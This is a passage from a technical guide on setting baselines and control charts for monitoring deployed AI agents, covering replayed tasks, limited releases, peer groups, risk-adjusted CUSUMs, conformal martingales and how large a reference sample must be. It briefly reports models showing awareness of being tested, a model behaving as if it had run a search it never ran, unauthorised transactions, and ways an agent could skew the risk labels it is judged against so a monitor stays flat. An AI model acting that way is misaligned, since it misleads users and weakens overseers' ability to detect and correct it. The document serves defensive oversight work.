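Replayed tasks look much more like real use. With GPT-5.2, all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. The match may be getting harder to maintain. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, against 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is rough because several models produced it.

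The replays were useful but uneven predictors of production rates. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. An error of a factor of two is acceptable when deciding whether to release a model, but too large for a control chart, where setting the baseline at 1% instead of 2% would put the support agent's ordinary days close to the alarm threshold.

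Replay's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in production was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from production had to come from the replay set-up rather than the choice of conversations. The set-up caused most of the largest errors, and without its faults the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

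For agents, tools are the hard part of the set-up. A replayed run must not pay out a second refund, so the payment system has to be simulated. OpenAI uses another language model to write the tool's replies. When that model had little information, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% means that the judge could not tell the two apart. In the later test with Astra, it was 42.6%.

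Replay is also limited because the new model continues a conversation that its predecessor began, so the predecessor's style stays in the record. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the last messages in such conversations, and the identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Replaying a single response also leaves out how the customer would have reacted, so it can provide a rate of bad responses but not the distribution of tool calls over a whole complaint.

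A company without recorded tasks of its own could replay public conversations, but the results would be less accurate. When Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### A limited or supervised release

In a limited release, the agent handles only some of its real tasks, using real tools. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra at first, then made it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. Staff are a convenient first group, but their traffic differs from traffic outside the company, so OpenAI treats its results from internal coding tasks more as a signal about internal risk than as a measure of external safety.

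The support company can avoid much of this difference by sending the new agent a random 5% of all complaints. If it chose easy complaints or customers who volunteer, the baseline would describe only those cases. Random assignment also means that the old agent handles the same kinds of complaint on the same days, so the company can compare the two directly. The drawback is that 5% of the traffic is only 25 runs a day, and at the usual rate four weeks of it would yield about three confirmed violations.

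Supervision makes the release safer and lets a person label violations as they happen, but it can change the behaviour the company is trying to measure. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy telling them when to stop and ask for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. A baseline taken while the support agent has to ask before every refund would no longer be valid after the company dropped that rule. The company should either keep the rule after the reference period or drop it before the period begins.

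### The first weeks of full production

Full production matches the monitor's working conditions more closely than any other source. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting initial production data over a representative period, because actual performance may differ from the thresholds the system met for release. The period should include busy and quiet times and seasonal changes. The page also allows a baseline from training data or a validation set, but for an agent this would have the same problems as tests.

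The time needed to collect a representative sample depends on the work. Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend that the sample span enough time to show both short-term and long-term variation. If the support company sends its bills on the first of the month, three weeks of runs may not include a billing day, and the first billing day during monitoring would then look like a fault in the agent.

Starting on the day of release is also unwise, since operators tend to correct prompts and permissions in the first days. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's production rates from day 7 to day 21. Rates of misbehaviour still varied considerably after release. For the typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and other adjustments may explain part of that, which is a reason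 to log them. An agent with memory also changes slowly on its own. Richard and colleagues observe that such an agent is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Its first weeks show how it behaves with little in its memory.

The main objection to this source is that the agent is already serving everyone before the baseline that should protect them exists. Any misbehaviour in those weeks also goes into the baseline. People therefore have to read a sample of the runs during the reference period, and fixed rules, such as a cap on refunds, have to guard against misbehaviour until the chart is ready.

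### The predecessor and similar agents

If the new agent replaces an older version, the operator already has a rough baseline in the older version's behaviour, and assuming that nothing will change is a reasonable forecast. Williams and colleagues tested whether replay predicted GPT-5.4's production rates in 20 categories of misbehaviour better than the previous model's rates did. Replay was more accurate in 11 categories but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the true rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less.

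The old rates are therefore a good guide to behaviour that the new version doesn't change, but nobody knows in advance which behaviour that will be. Responses in the category "emotional reliance" occurred about 13 times per 100,000 under the old model and 32 times under the new one, while replay predicted 11. An operator can start with a predecessor's figures and correct them as new data arrives. This method falls under the topic of starting a monitor without a reference period.

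Agents that do similar work at the same time are another possible reference. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes comparing each agent with a "peer group" that shares its purpose, deployment, framework or role. A recognised authority would sign each group's membership list, partly because an agent that falsely claimed membership could benefit from a more permissive baseline. Each baseline would record measures such as events per minute, the number of different tools used and the cost per task. Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit, rather than a standard, and its stated expiry date was 17 October 2026.

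A peer group helps most when each agent has few runs, or when one agent's behaviour may have shifted so slowly that its own history no longer shows the change. It helps much less when all the members use the same model from an outside provider, because an update to that model changes the whole group's behaviour at once and no member stands out.

Pooling also hides differences between members. Suppose each agent's daily average of tool calls varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the agents' long-run averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled standard deviation is

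$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.04$$

If one agent starts making one more call per run, the shift is 3.3 standard deviations on its own chart but slightly less than one on the pooled chart. Jones-Farmer and colleagues similarly advise factories with several machines doing the same job to sample each machine before their output mixes and to monitor each stream separately. For agents, the group can supply the estimate of ordinary spread while each agent keeps its own centre line, provided the agents vary by similar amounts.

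### Matching the source to the situation

Most operators will use more than one source, in the order in which the runs become available.

| Situation | Main source for the baseline | Supporting sources |
|---|---|---|
| New agent with no predecessor | Limited release to a random share of tasks | Tests, to check the measure and the logging |
| New model or prompt in an existing agent | Predecessor's rates until the new version has enough runs of its own | Replay, to find measures likely to move; a random share of live tasks |
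| Actions that are costly or hard to undo | Supervised release, under approval rules that will stay in force | Replay with simulated tools beforehand |
| Many routine runs, with mistakes that are cheap to fix | Full production, after the first days of corrections | People reading a sample of runs throughout |
| Many similar agents with few runs each | Peer group for the spread, each agent's own runs for the centre | Records of which agents share a model |
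| Violations too rare to appear in any reference sample | None gives a usable rate | Tests with known violations, to see whether the monitor catches them |

Wherever a reference run comes from, the operator can later judge whether it still applies only if its circumstances were recorded. The record needs at least six items.

| Item | What to store with each run |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version that answered, and settings such as reasoning effort |
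| Prompt | The full standing instructions, or a code that identifies their exact text |
| Tools | The tools on offer and their versions, and whether they were real or simulated |
| Permissions | What the agent could do alone, what needed approval, and any approval given |
| Memory state | A copy of the stored memory at the start of the run, or a reference to one |
| Task type | A category based on the customer's request, not on what the agent did |

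The date and source of the run belong there too, so that nobody mixes tests with production by accident. Task type has to come from the request because the operator will need it to tell changes in the tasks from changes in the agent. If the company sorted runs by the tools the agent used, an agent that began issuing refunds for delivery questions would appear to be receiving more refund requests.

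Sharif's draft also requires a signed log entry whenever somebody deploys code, updates a component or changes the model version. An abrupt shift in behaviour with no such entry before it is then suspicious in itself. The log also shows whether the agent was changed during the reference period. If someone edited the support agent's prompt on day 9 of a 21-day period, the company has one sample of eight days and another of about twelve, and should check that they are consistent before combining them.

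## Separating changes in the agent from changes in its tasks

Suppose the company sorts the support agent's runs by task type and finds that the checker flags 1% of routine tasks, such as delivery questions, and 5% of hard ones, such as disputed refunds. Three-quarters of tasks are routine, so the overall share of flagged runs is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, the usual figure. Then a courier starts losing parcels, and the task mix (the proportions of different kinds of task) shifts to half routine and half hard. The share of flagged runs rises to 3%, and the chart gives an alarm after about eight days on average, even though the agent handles each kind of task exactly as before.

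A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a change in the agent. Suppose hard tasks fall to 10% of the total while the agent's flag rate on them doubles to 10%. If its flag rate on the other tasks is 1%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, and the chart shows no clear change.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The monitor compared the recent distribution of their scores with a stored reference. False alarms rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic, unless the alarm thresholds were set using equally mixed traffic.

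### Charting like with like

The obvious remedy is to chart routine and hard tasks separately. Quality engineers call this kind of grouping rational subgrouping. They group the data so that an assignable cause produces a difference between groups, not extra spread within them. This helps because, according to Jones-Farmer and colleagues, a change in an average is easier to detect and diagnose than a change in spread. For example, if a fault could affect a single eight-hour shift, they would sample each shift separately. An agent's operator could group runs by day, task type, customer account or prompt version, depending on which causes seem likely. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that groups aren't rational just because each has more than one observation. If the company tends to edit the agent's prompt at noon, a daily total mixes runs from before and after the edit.

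On an ordinary day the support agent has 375 routine runs and 125 hard ones. With three-sigma limits, the alarm goes off at 10 flagged routine runs or 14 flagged hard ones. The company recalculates these thresholds each day from the number of runs of each type. When the mix shifts to 250 of each, the thresholds become 8 for routine runs and 23 for hard ones, so the courier's problems no longer look like a fault in the agent.

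Two separate charts together produce a false alarm about every 110 days, more often than one combined chart. Raising both ordinary thresholds by one flagged run reduces this to about one every 320 days, which matches the combined chart. The separate charts still detect some real changes sooner. If the share of flagged runs doubles on routine tasks only, the routine chart gives an alarm after about a week on average, while the combined chart takes more than two weeks because the flags on hard tasks add noise.

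Splitting runs by task type works only if each type has enough runs. With twenty equally common task types, each would have 25 runs a day and, at a 2% flag rate, an average of one flagged run every two days.

### When daily rates vary more than the binomial model allows

The mix also varies from day to day without any lasting change. Suppose the share of hard tasks has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around its average of 25%. Each extra point of hard tasks adds 0.04 points to the expected share of flagged runs, so the mix alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of 0.40 points. The binomial calculation gave 0.63 points for chance within a day. The two variances add:

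$$\sqrt{0.63^2 + 0.40^2} \approx 0.75$$

Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning more variation than the binomial model allows. Including the extra component raises the alarm threshold from 20 flagged runs to 22.

The correction is modest for an agent with few runs, but it grows with volume. At 50,000 runs a day, the binomial part shrinks to 0.06 points while the part due to the task mix stays at 0.40. An ordinary chart's limits would then be so close to the centre line that about two days in three would fall outside them even with nothing wrong.

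An operator who does not know where the extra variation comes from can still measure it. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes what he calls the p′ ("p prime") chart. First, convert each day's share *p*<sub>i</sub> into the number of binomial standard deviations σ<sub>i</sub> by which it differs from the average. Next, take the absolute difference between each value and the one before it, average these differences, and divide by 1.128, a constant that turns an average difference between neighbouring normal values into a standard deviation. Finally, multiply the binomial limits by the result:

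$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \bar p}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_z = \frac{\text{average of } |z_i - z_{i-1}|}{1.128}, \qquad \text{limits} = \bar p \pm 3\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_z$$

If the data really are binomial, σ<sub>z</sub> comes out near 1 and the limits barely change. The limits still widen on days with few runs, which is an advantage over charting the daily shares as individual measurements.

The textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* shows how large the factor σ<sub>z</sub> can be. It uses twenty weeks of emergency attendances in the English health service, roughly 280,000 a week, of which hospitals saw about 95% within four hours. The binomial limits are about 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, and sixteen of the twenty weeks fall outside them. Multiplying the width of the limits by σ<sub>z</sub>, which is about 10.7 in these data, brings all twenty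 weeks inside.

However, the p′ chart treats any variation in the daily rates during the reference period as ordinary, even if an intermittent fault in the agent caused it. Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn that overdispersion may be a sign of badly chosen subgroups, so it is worth looking for the source before widening the limits. The p′ chart also does not solve the courier problem. Because σ<sub>z</sub> is calculated from differences between neighbouring days, it reflects short-term variation and not lasting shifts. A move to a half-and-half mix would still trigger an alarm, but after two or three weeks instead of eight days.

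### When runs depend on one another

All these calculations treat runs as independent once the task type is known. Runs that share a customer, a codebase or a stored memory may not be. If groups of *m* runs on the same day have a correlation of ρ between any two members, the variance of the daily share grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 500 runs come from 50 business customers with ten runs each, and ρ is 0.1. The variance is then 1.9 times the binomial variance, so the standard deviation is 38% larger. This clustering is another source of overdispersion, which a p′ chart would allow for.

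Dependence between days needs a different treatment. When high days tend to follow high days (positive autocorrelation), neighbouring values are similar, so limits based on the differences between them come out too narrow. At a correlation of 0.5 between one day and the next, limits meant to be at three standard deviations would really be at 2.1, and about one ordinary day in thirty would fall outside. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model, predict each day from the days before it, and chart the prediction errors, or residuals. In the simplest model

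$$x_t = \mu + \phi\,(x_{t-1} - \mu) + e_t$$

the residual is *e*<sub>t</sub>. If the support agent averages 6 tool calls per run, φ is 0.5 and yesterday's figure was 6.6, the model predicts 6.3 for today. A figure of 6.9 then gives a residual of 0.6.

Residual charts are poor at detecting lasting shifts, because the model's forecasts soon adjust towards the new level. With φ at 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation appears in full on the first day and at about 0.58 of a residual standard deviation each day after that. The average wait for an alarm grows from 44 days to about four months. Jones-Farmer and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the level of the process as well as the residuals. This matters particularly for an agent with memory, which might store a false rule about refunds and apply it for weeks. In that case the persistence is the fault, and a model that treats persistence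 as normal will remove most of the evidence from the residuals.

### Adjusting each run for its expected risk

Separate charts become impractical when there are many task types, or when details such as order size also affect the chance of a flag. Risk adjustment uses each run's task to predict its chance of being flagged, then charts how far the outcomes depart from the predictions. On a day with 250 routine and 250 hard tasks, the predictions add up to 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 flagged runs, so 15 flags would match the prediction.

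Monitoring surgeons raises the same problem, because the best surgeons often get the sickest patients. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, with 461 deaths within 30 days of surgery. They used the first two years of data to predict each patient's risk from the Parsonnet score, which is based on facts known before the operation, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. The predicted risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

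Their chart is a CUSUM that compares two hypotheses after every patient: that the odds of death are as predicted, or that they are *R* times higher. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Each outcome adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the second hypothesis. For a run with predicted risk *p*, the score is

$$W = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{R}{1 - p + Rp} & \text{if the checker flags the run} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1}{1 - p + Rp} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

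and the running total is max(0, previous total + *W*).

With *R* = 2, the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds. A flagged routine run, with *p* = 0.01, scores ln(2/1.01) = +0.683, and an unflagged one scores −0.010. For a hard run, with *p* = 0.05, the scores are +0.644 and −0.049. A flag counts for slightly less on a hard task, but most of the adjustment comes from the unflagged runs, because an unflagged hard run lowers the total by about five times as much as an unflagged routine one.

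On a day split evenly between routine and hard runs, with 3 routine runs and 12 hard ones flagged, the adjusted scores add up to −4.3, so the running total stays near zero. If the company gave every run the same predicted risk of 2%, the same day would add 0.5 to the total, and enough days like it would trigger an alarm.

In the surgical data, the adjustment reversed two conclusions. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled unusually good performance around March 1995. After adjustment, the trainees were doing about as well as expected with their lower-risk patients. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled too many deaths at the end of 1994, and that alarm also disappeared after adjustment. Steiner and colleagues tested how much these results depended on the fitted risk model by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples of the first two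 years of data. The conclusion about the trainees held up well, but the one about the experienced surgeon was less certain, because the 95th percentile of the recalculated charts briefly crossed the limit in mid-1995.

If serious trouble arose during a trainee's operation, an experienced surgeon took over and the patient counted in the surgeon's record, which made the trainee's results look better. An agent that passes difficult complaints to people would also look better if the company left escalated runs out of the agent's chart.

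A CUSUM of observed minus predicted outcomes is easier to explain than one that uses a log-likelihood score, but it detects changes more slowly. Steiner and colleagues tuned both kinds to average 9,600 patients between false alarms. When the odds of death doubled, the log-likelihood CUSUM took an average of 215 patients to raise an alarm, while the observed-minus-predicted CUSUM took 485. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner also find by simulation that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better than the variable life adjusted display, a graph widely used to follow surgeons' results patient by patient.

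The 9,600 patients represented about nine years of surgery at that centre. The support agent handles as many runs in 19 days, so it needs a higher threshold. No single threshold suits every mix of cases. Risk adjustment corrects the expected outcome for each patient, but *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015) reports that with a fixed threshold, the average time between false alarms still varies considerably between groups of patients with different risks. It proposes recalculating the threshold by simulation for each new patient, which keeps the chance of a false alarm steady as the mix changes.

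Adjustment can also account for changes in how people use a system. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a model that predicts patients' risk and clinicians who came to rely on it more heavily. A CUSUM of the model's raw error rate gave far too many false alarms, because treatment changed the outcomes the model had predicted. A CUSUM that compared untreated outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk kept false alarms at the intended rate.

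### Why the adjustment model and the limits need separate data

A fitted model follows some of the chance variation in the data used to fit it, so its errors are smaller on those data than on new data. Limits based on the smaller errors are too narrow. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore split the reference sample in time order. The first part is used to fit the model, and the operator sets the limits from the model's residuals on the second part.

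The effect can be large. Suppose the company fits a regression with 15 coefficients to 60 daily values. The residual variance will be about 1 − 15/60 = 75% of the true error variance on those 60 days, and about 1 + 15/60 = 125% on new days. Limits set at three standard deviations of the old residuals are then only 2.3 standard deviations of the new ones, so false alarms would come about every 50 days instead of every 370. A model of individual runs has far more data to learn from, but it can also have far more coefficients, so the same precaution applies.

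### Conformal test martingales

The charts described so far need a model of how the measure varies. A conformal test martingale avoids this by using ranks and bets. The operator gives each run a strangeness score, such as the gap between its number of tool calls and the number expected for its task. The operator then calculates *p*, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so *p* is uniform between 0 and 1 regardless of how the scores are distributed.

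The third step is to bet against that uniformity. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money, and each run multiplies it by

$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where the gambler must choose ε before seeing *p*. Choosing ε = −1 is a bet on strange runs: a *p* of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48, and a *p* of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. While nothing has changed, *p* averages 0.5 and the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy can expect to win. If runs become stranger, the money grows. Suppose every run after a change ranks among the strangest 40%. The money then grows by about 29% per run and passes 100 units after about 18 runs.

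As in Li's test for a changed judge, if nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches *c* units is at most 1/*c* (Ville's inequality). An alarm threshold of 100 units therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, whereas a Shewhart chart is certain to raise one eventually.

The basic method has two practical difficulties. The first is that, after a change, the new scores join the pool used for ranking, and later runs begin to look typical again. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes versions that rank every run against a fixed reference sample. A finite sample only approximates the true distribution, so these versions deduct a small amount from each bet to allow for the error. With 1,000 reference runs and a simple 95% error band, *p* must differ from 0.5 by more than 0.043 on average before a bet can profit.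 The second difficulty is that a gambler who keeps betting during a long quiet period loses money and has to win it back after the change. In an earlier fixed-reference method, the median detection delay grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary observations. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times. Those who have not yet started have lost nothing, and the method detects late changes two to five times faster.

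Even with these improvements, the guarantee holds only if the runs are exchangeable, meaning every order of the same runs is equally likely. A lasting change in the task mix breaks this condition, so the courier's lost parcels could trigger an alarm here too. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models in general, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops.

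### Weighting the reference runs: WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the condition by weighting the reference runs so that they resemble current inputs. Each run's weight is its input's current frequency divided by that input's frequency in the reference sample. When the support agent's mix of routine and hard inputs moves from 75/25 to 50/50, a routine reference run gets a weight of 50/75 = 0.67 and a hard one gets 50/25 = 2. The weighted reference sample then has 3% flagged runs, the rate expected from an unchanged agent on the new mix.

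WATCH estimates the weights while it runs, using a classifier trained to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and weighting begins when it detects a shift. If the main martingale also raises an alarm, this suggests that the inputs have shifted too far for weighting to work. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, which for an agent would mean that it is behaving differently on the same tasks.

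Prinster and colleagues tested the ordinary and weighted martingales on a survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The change was harmless, since the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, but the ordinary martingale gave an alarm. The weighted one did not. In another experiment, they brightened photographs to varying degrees. The ordinary martingale gave an alarm at the mildest brightening, with more than half the images untouched. The weighted one gave no alarm at the mildest level or at a middle level, but gave one at the most severe, with 30% of images untouched.

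Weighting barely slowed detection when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. On three data sets, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, and the ordinary one 115, 192 and 170. An older method that tracks the model's error rate directly, with the same limit on false alarms, needed between 475 and 813. Operators who can accept occasional false alarms can use a faster variant, which guarantees only a minimum average run length before a false alarm and took 102, 156 and 143 observations.

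All these tests used small neural networks that predict numbers or classify images, and Prinster and colleagues name AI agents as future work. Their theory also requires that a new observation depend only on which observations came before it, not on their order, a condition missing from earlier versions of the paper. An agent whose memory gives most weight to its latest entries would violate this condition.

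The weights can also fail without any warning. Leong tried similar reweighting with four safety classifiers, describing each text by a long list of numbers taken from inside the classifier. For three of the four, the model that estimated the weights could separate old texts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every reference text the same minimum weight, as if none resembled the current texts. The adjustment stopped working, but the program reported no error. Compressing each list to 32 numbers helped on the one kind of shift where Leong measured the result. The support company could simplify further by estimating its weights from a handful of task types, so that it can read the estimated mix and check whether it makes sense.

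### Where adjustment fails

Every form of adjustment depends on the reference sample containing tasks like the current ones. If the company launches a subscription service, it will have no record of how often the checker flags cancellation requests. A risk model will still produce a prediction from the old tasks that look most similar, but that prediction may be badly wrong. Until the new tasks have a history of their own, it is sensible to keep their runs off the adjusted chart, report how many there are, and have people read a sample. Steiner and colleagues recommend having an independent expert examine the cases behind any alarm for risk factors missing from the model, such as lung disease, which the Parsonnet score omits.

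Another weakness is the task label. In practice a classifier will probably assign it, and mistakes leave part of the mix effect in place. This would happen, for example, if the classifier mislabelled 20% of routine tasks as hard and 20% of hard tasks as routine.

| Flagged runs | 75/25 mix | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Labelled routine | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Labelled hard | 3.3% | 4.2% |

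Both groups appear to get worse although the agent has not changed, because each now contains more hard tasks. An adjustment based on these labels predicts an overall share of 2.3% after the shift, so it accounts for only 0.3 points of the one-point rise. Updating the classifier can also make the task mix appear to shift, so the classifier needs the same pinning and stored test items as a judge model.

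Adjustment is most misleading when the agent influences the variable used to adjust. Suppose customers' requests stay at 75% routine and 25% hard, but the agent starts turning one routine request in three into a refund investigation, and the checker flags 5% of these, as it does for other hard tasks. If the company labels runs by what the agent did, half of them now count as hard. The checker flags 3% of all runs, which matches the risk model's prediction, so the adjusted chart stays flat. These are the same figures as when the courier lost parcels, but this time the agent has changed.

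Steiner and colleagues saw the same danger in surgery. Some risk factors depend on the surgeon's own judgement, and a surgeon who overstates them, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than predicted. An agent that plans its own subtasks or rates their difficulty can similarly distort the prediction it is judged against, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

That is why the task type has to come from the customer's request, and any other variable in the model should also be fixed before the agent acts. With such labels, the model in the refund example would predict 2% and the extra point would remain visible. But the agent can still affect the requests it receives. A customer who gets a poor answer may write again with a harder complaint, and the adjustment would then attribute a problem the agent had caused to the difficulty of the task. The company can reduce this error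 by labelling each case from the customer's first message and counting follow-ups as part of the original run.

It should also keep charting the unadjusted share of flagged runs and the task mix. If the mix changes while the adjusted chart stays flat, somebody has to find out why, by checking the courier's records or reading a sample of the additional hard tasks. Answers to a probe set need no adjustment and can help settle the question.

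## Deciding how many reference runs are enough

The limits on a control chart are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. For the chart of tool calls, the support company has to estimate both the average of the daily figure and its standard deviation. If it has 50 days of data, and the daily figures are normal and independent, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{98}} \approx 10\%$$

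Control limits lie far out in the tail of the distribution, so a small error in the estimated standard deviation changes the false alarm rate a lot. If the estimate is 10% too low, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are really at 2.7, and false alarms come every 144 days on average instead of every 370. If it is 10% too high, they come about every 1,030 days. Near three standard deviations, each 1% of error in the estimate changes the average time between false alarms by roughly 10%.

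The average also has an error, of about 0.14 standard deviations. This matters little on a Shewhart chart, because one limit moves closer as the other moves away, and the average run length falls only from 370 to 337. It matters more on a CUSUM, which adds up the offset every day. If the company sets the average 0.14 standard deviations too low, a CUSUM for rises with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4 gives a false alarm about every 140 days instead of every 336. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports the same pattern for CUSUM and EWMA charts in general, strongest in those designed to detect small shifts.

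The chart of flagged runs needs fewer days, because the binomial formula gives the spread once the company knows the average share. Thirty days give 15,000 runs, so the estimated share of 2% has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. An error of that size can still move the alarm threshold from 20 flagged runs to 19 or 21, which changes the average time between false alarms from 315 days to 150 or 690.

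### Why a good average can hide a bad chart

The usual advice in quality engineering was to collect 20 to 30 samples of five measurements and then treat the resulting control limits as exact. Quesenberry (1992) tested such advice by simulation in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*. For charts of single values, he generated a reference sample, set three-sigma limits from it, and drew new values from the same distribution until one fell outside the limits. He repeated this many times for each sample size.

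| Reference values | Average run length | Standard deviation of run length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 |
| Mean and spread known | 370 | 370 |

With small samples, many charts give false alarms early, but a few have such wide limits that they run for thousands of points without one. Those few raise the average run length, which makes small samples seem to give fewer false alarms. In the 50-day example, the two charts average 144 and 1,030 points between false alarms. The mean of those figures is 587, well above the planned 370, yet one of the two companies gets more than twice the false alarms it planned for. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 values, and found that charts needed around 2,000 to perform essentially as if the mean and spread were known.

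An operator has only one reference sample and must use the limits it produces. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm given those limits. An operator whose limits are too narrow will get too many false alarms, even if another operator's limits are too wide.

By this standard, even Quesenberry's 300 values are far too few. In *The Difficulty in Designing Shewhart X-bar and X Control Charts with Estimated Parameters*, Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues (2015) measured how much the in-control average run length varies between practitioners who collect different samples. They concluded that no realistic sample is large enough to give confidence that the average run length will be close to the intended value. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. Limiting the standard deviation of the conditional average run length to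 10% of its target requires knowing the standard deviation of the data to about 1%, which takes some 4,900 values, or 13 years of data at one value a day.

Setting a chart's limits so that its run length, averaged over all reference samples, meets a target can cause more early false alarms. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, gives an example from earlier work on an EWMA chart that watches for increases in spread. Its designers had set the limits so that the overall average run length was 370 at every sample size. After a 20% increase in the standard deviation, the chart took 13 points on average to give an alarm when the limits came from 10 reference samples, and 23 when the true spread was known. This made it seem better to know less about the process. But a few extremely long runs inflate the average, so the designer has to tighten the limits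 to bring it back to 370, and the chart then gives more early false alarms for ordinary reference samples.

Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, dispute that the conditional figure is the right one. They defend self-starting charts, which begin after a few observations and update their own baseline. An operator who uses one correctly collects fresh starting data after every alarm, so each set of starting data produces a single run, and over many restarts the operator experiences the average over samples. The argument is sound for that procedure, but not for a company that investigates a false alarm, finds nothing and carries on with the same limits. That company carries the same baseline error into every run until it replaces the baseline.

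### Limits with a guarantee

If no affordable sample makes the estimates exact, the operator can widen the limits to allow for the error. Does and colleagues recommend choosing them so that most reference samples lead to an acceptable chart:

$$P(\text{conditional average run length} \ge \text{target}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With α = 0.1, nine companies in ten would meet the target, and the operator does not need to know whether its own sample was lucky. Albers and Kallenberg (2000), in *Estimation in Shewhart control charts*, found that correcting the limits could reduce the recommended 300 observations to 40. Jiang and Yang caution that the figure of 40 applies only to one kind of chart, with normally distributed data and a particular standard of accuracy.

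For single values from a normal distribution, the guaranteed limits are what statisticians call a tolerance interval. A good approximation to the multiplier, which replaces the usual 3, is

$$K = 3\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1 + 1/n)}{\chi^2_{0.10,\,n-1}}}$$

where the denominator is the value that a chi-square variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom falls below 10% of the time. The table applies this to a daily chart with a target of 370 days. Its second column gives the chance that ordinary three-sigma limits would produce more than twice the intended rate of false alarms. The last column assumes that the estimates happen to be exactly right.

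| Reference days | Chance of double the false alarms at K = 3 | K for a 90% guarantee | Average wait to detect a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 3.69 | 280 days |
| 50 | 28% | 3.50 | 160 days |
| 100 | 18% | 3.32 | 100 days |
| 300 | 4% | 3.17 | 67 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 55 days |
| Mean and spread known | 0% | 3.00 | 44 days |

Wider limits slow detection, greatly for small shifts on a Shewhart chart but only modestly for large ones. With 50 reference days, the time to detect a three-sigma shift grows from 2.0 days to 3.2. A company that can tolerate more false alarms can also lower the target. Guaranteeing 200 days instead of 370 reduces *K* to 3.27 and the time to detect a one-sigma shift to 86 days. The company could also re-estimate the limits from later data after a delay, instead of keeping them wide permanently.

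The formula covers only normal data and a Shewhart chart. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, give a general method that needs a computer but no special formula. It treats the reference sample as if it were the true process and simulates many other companies drawing their own reference samples from it:

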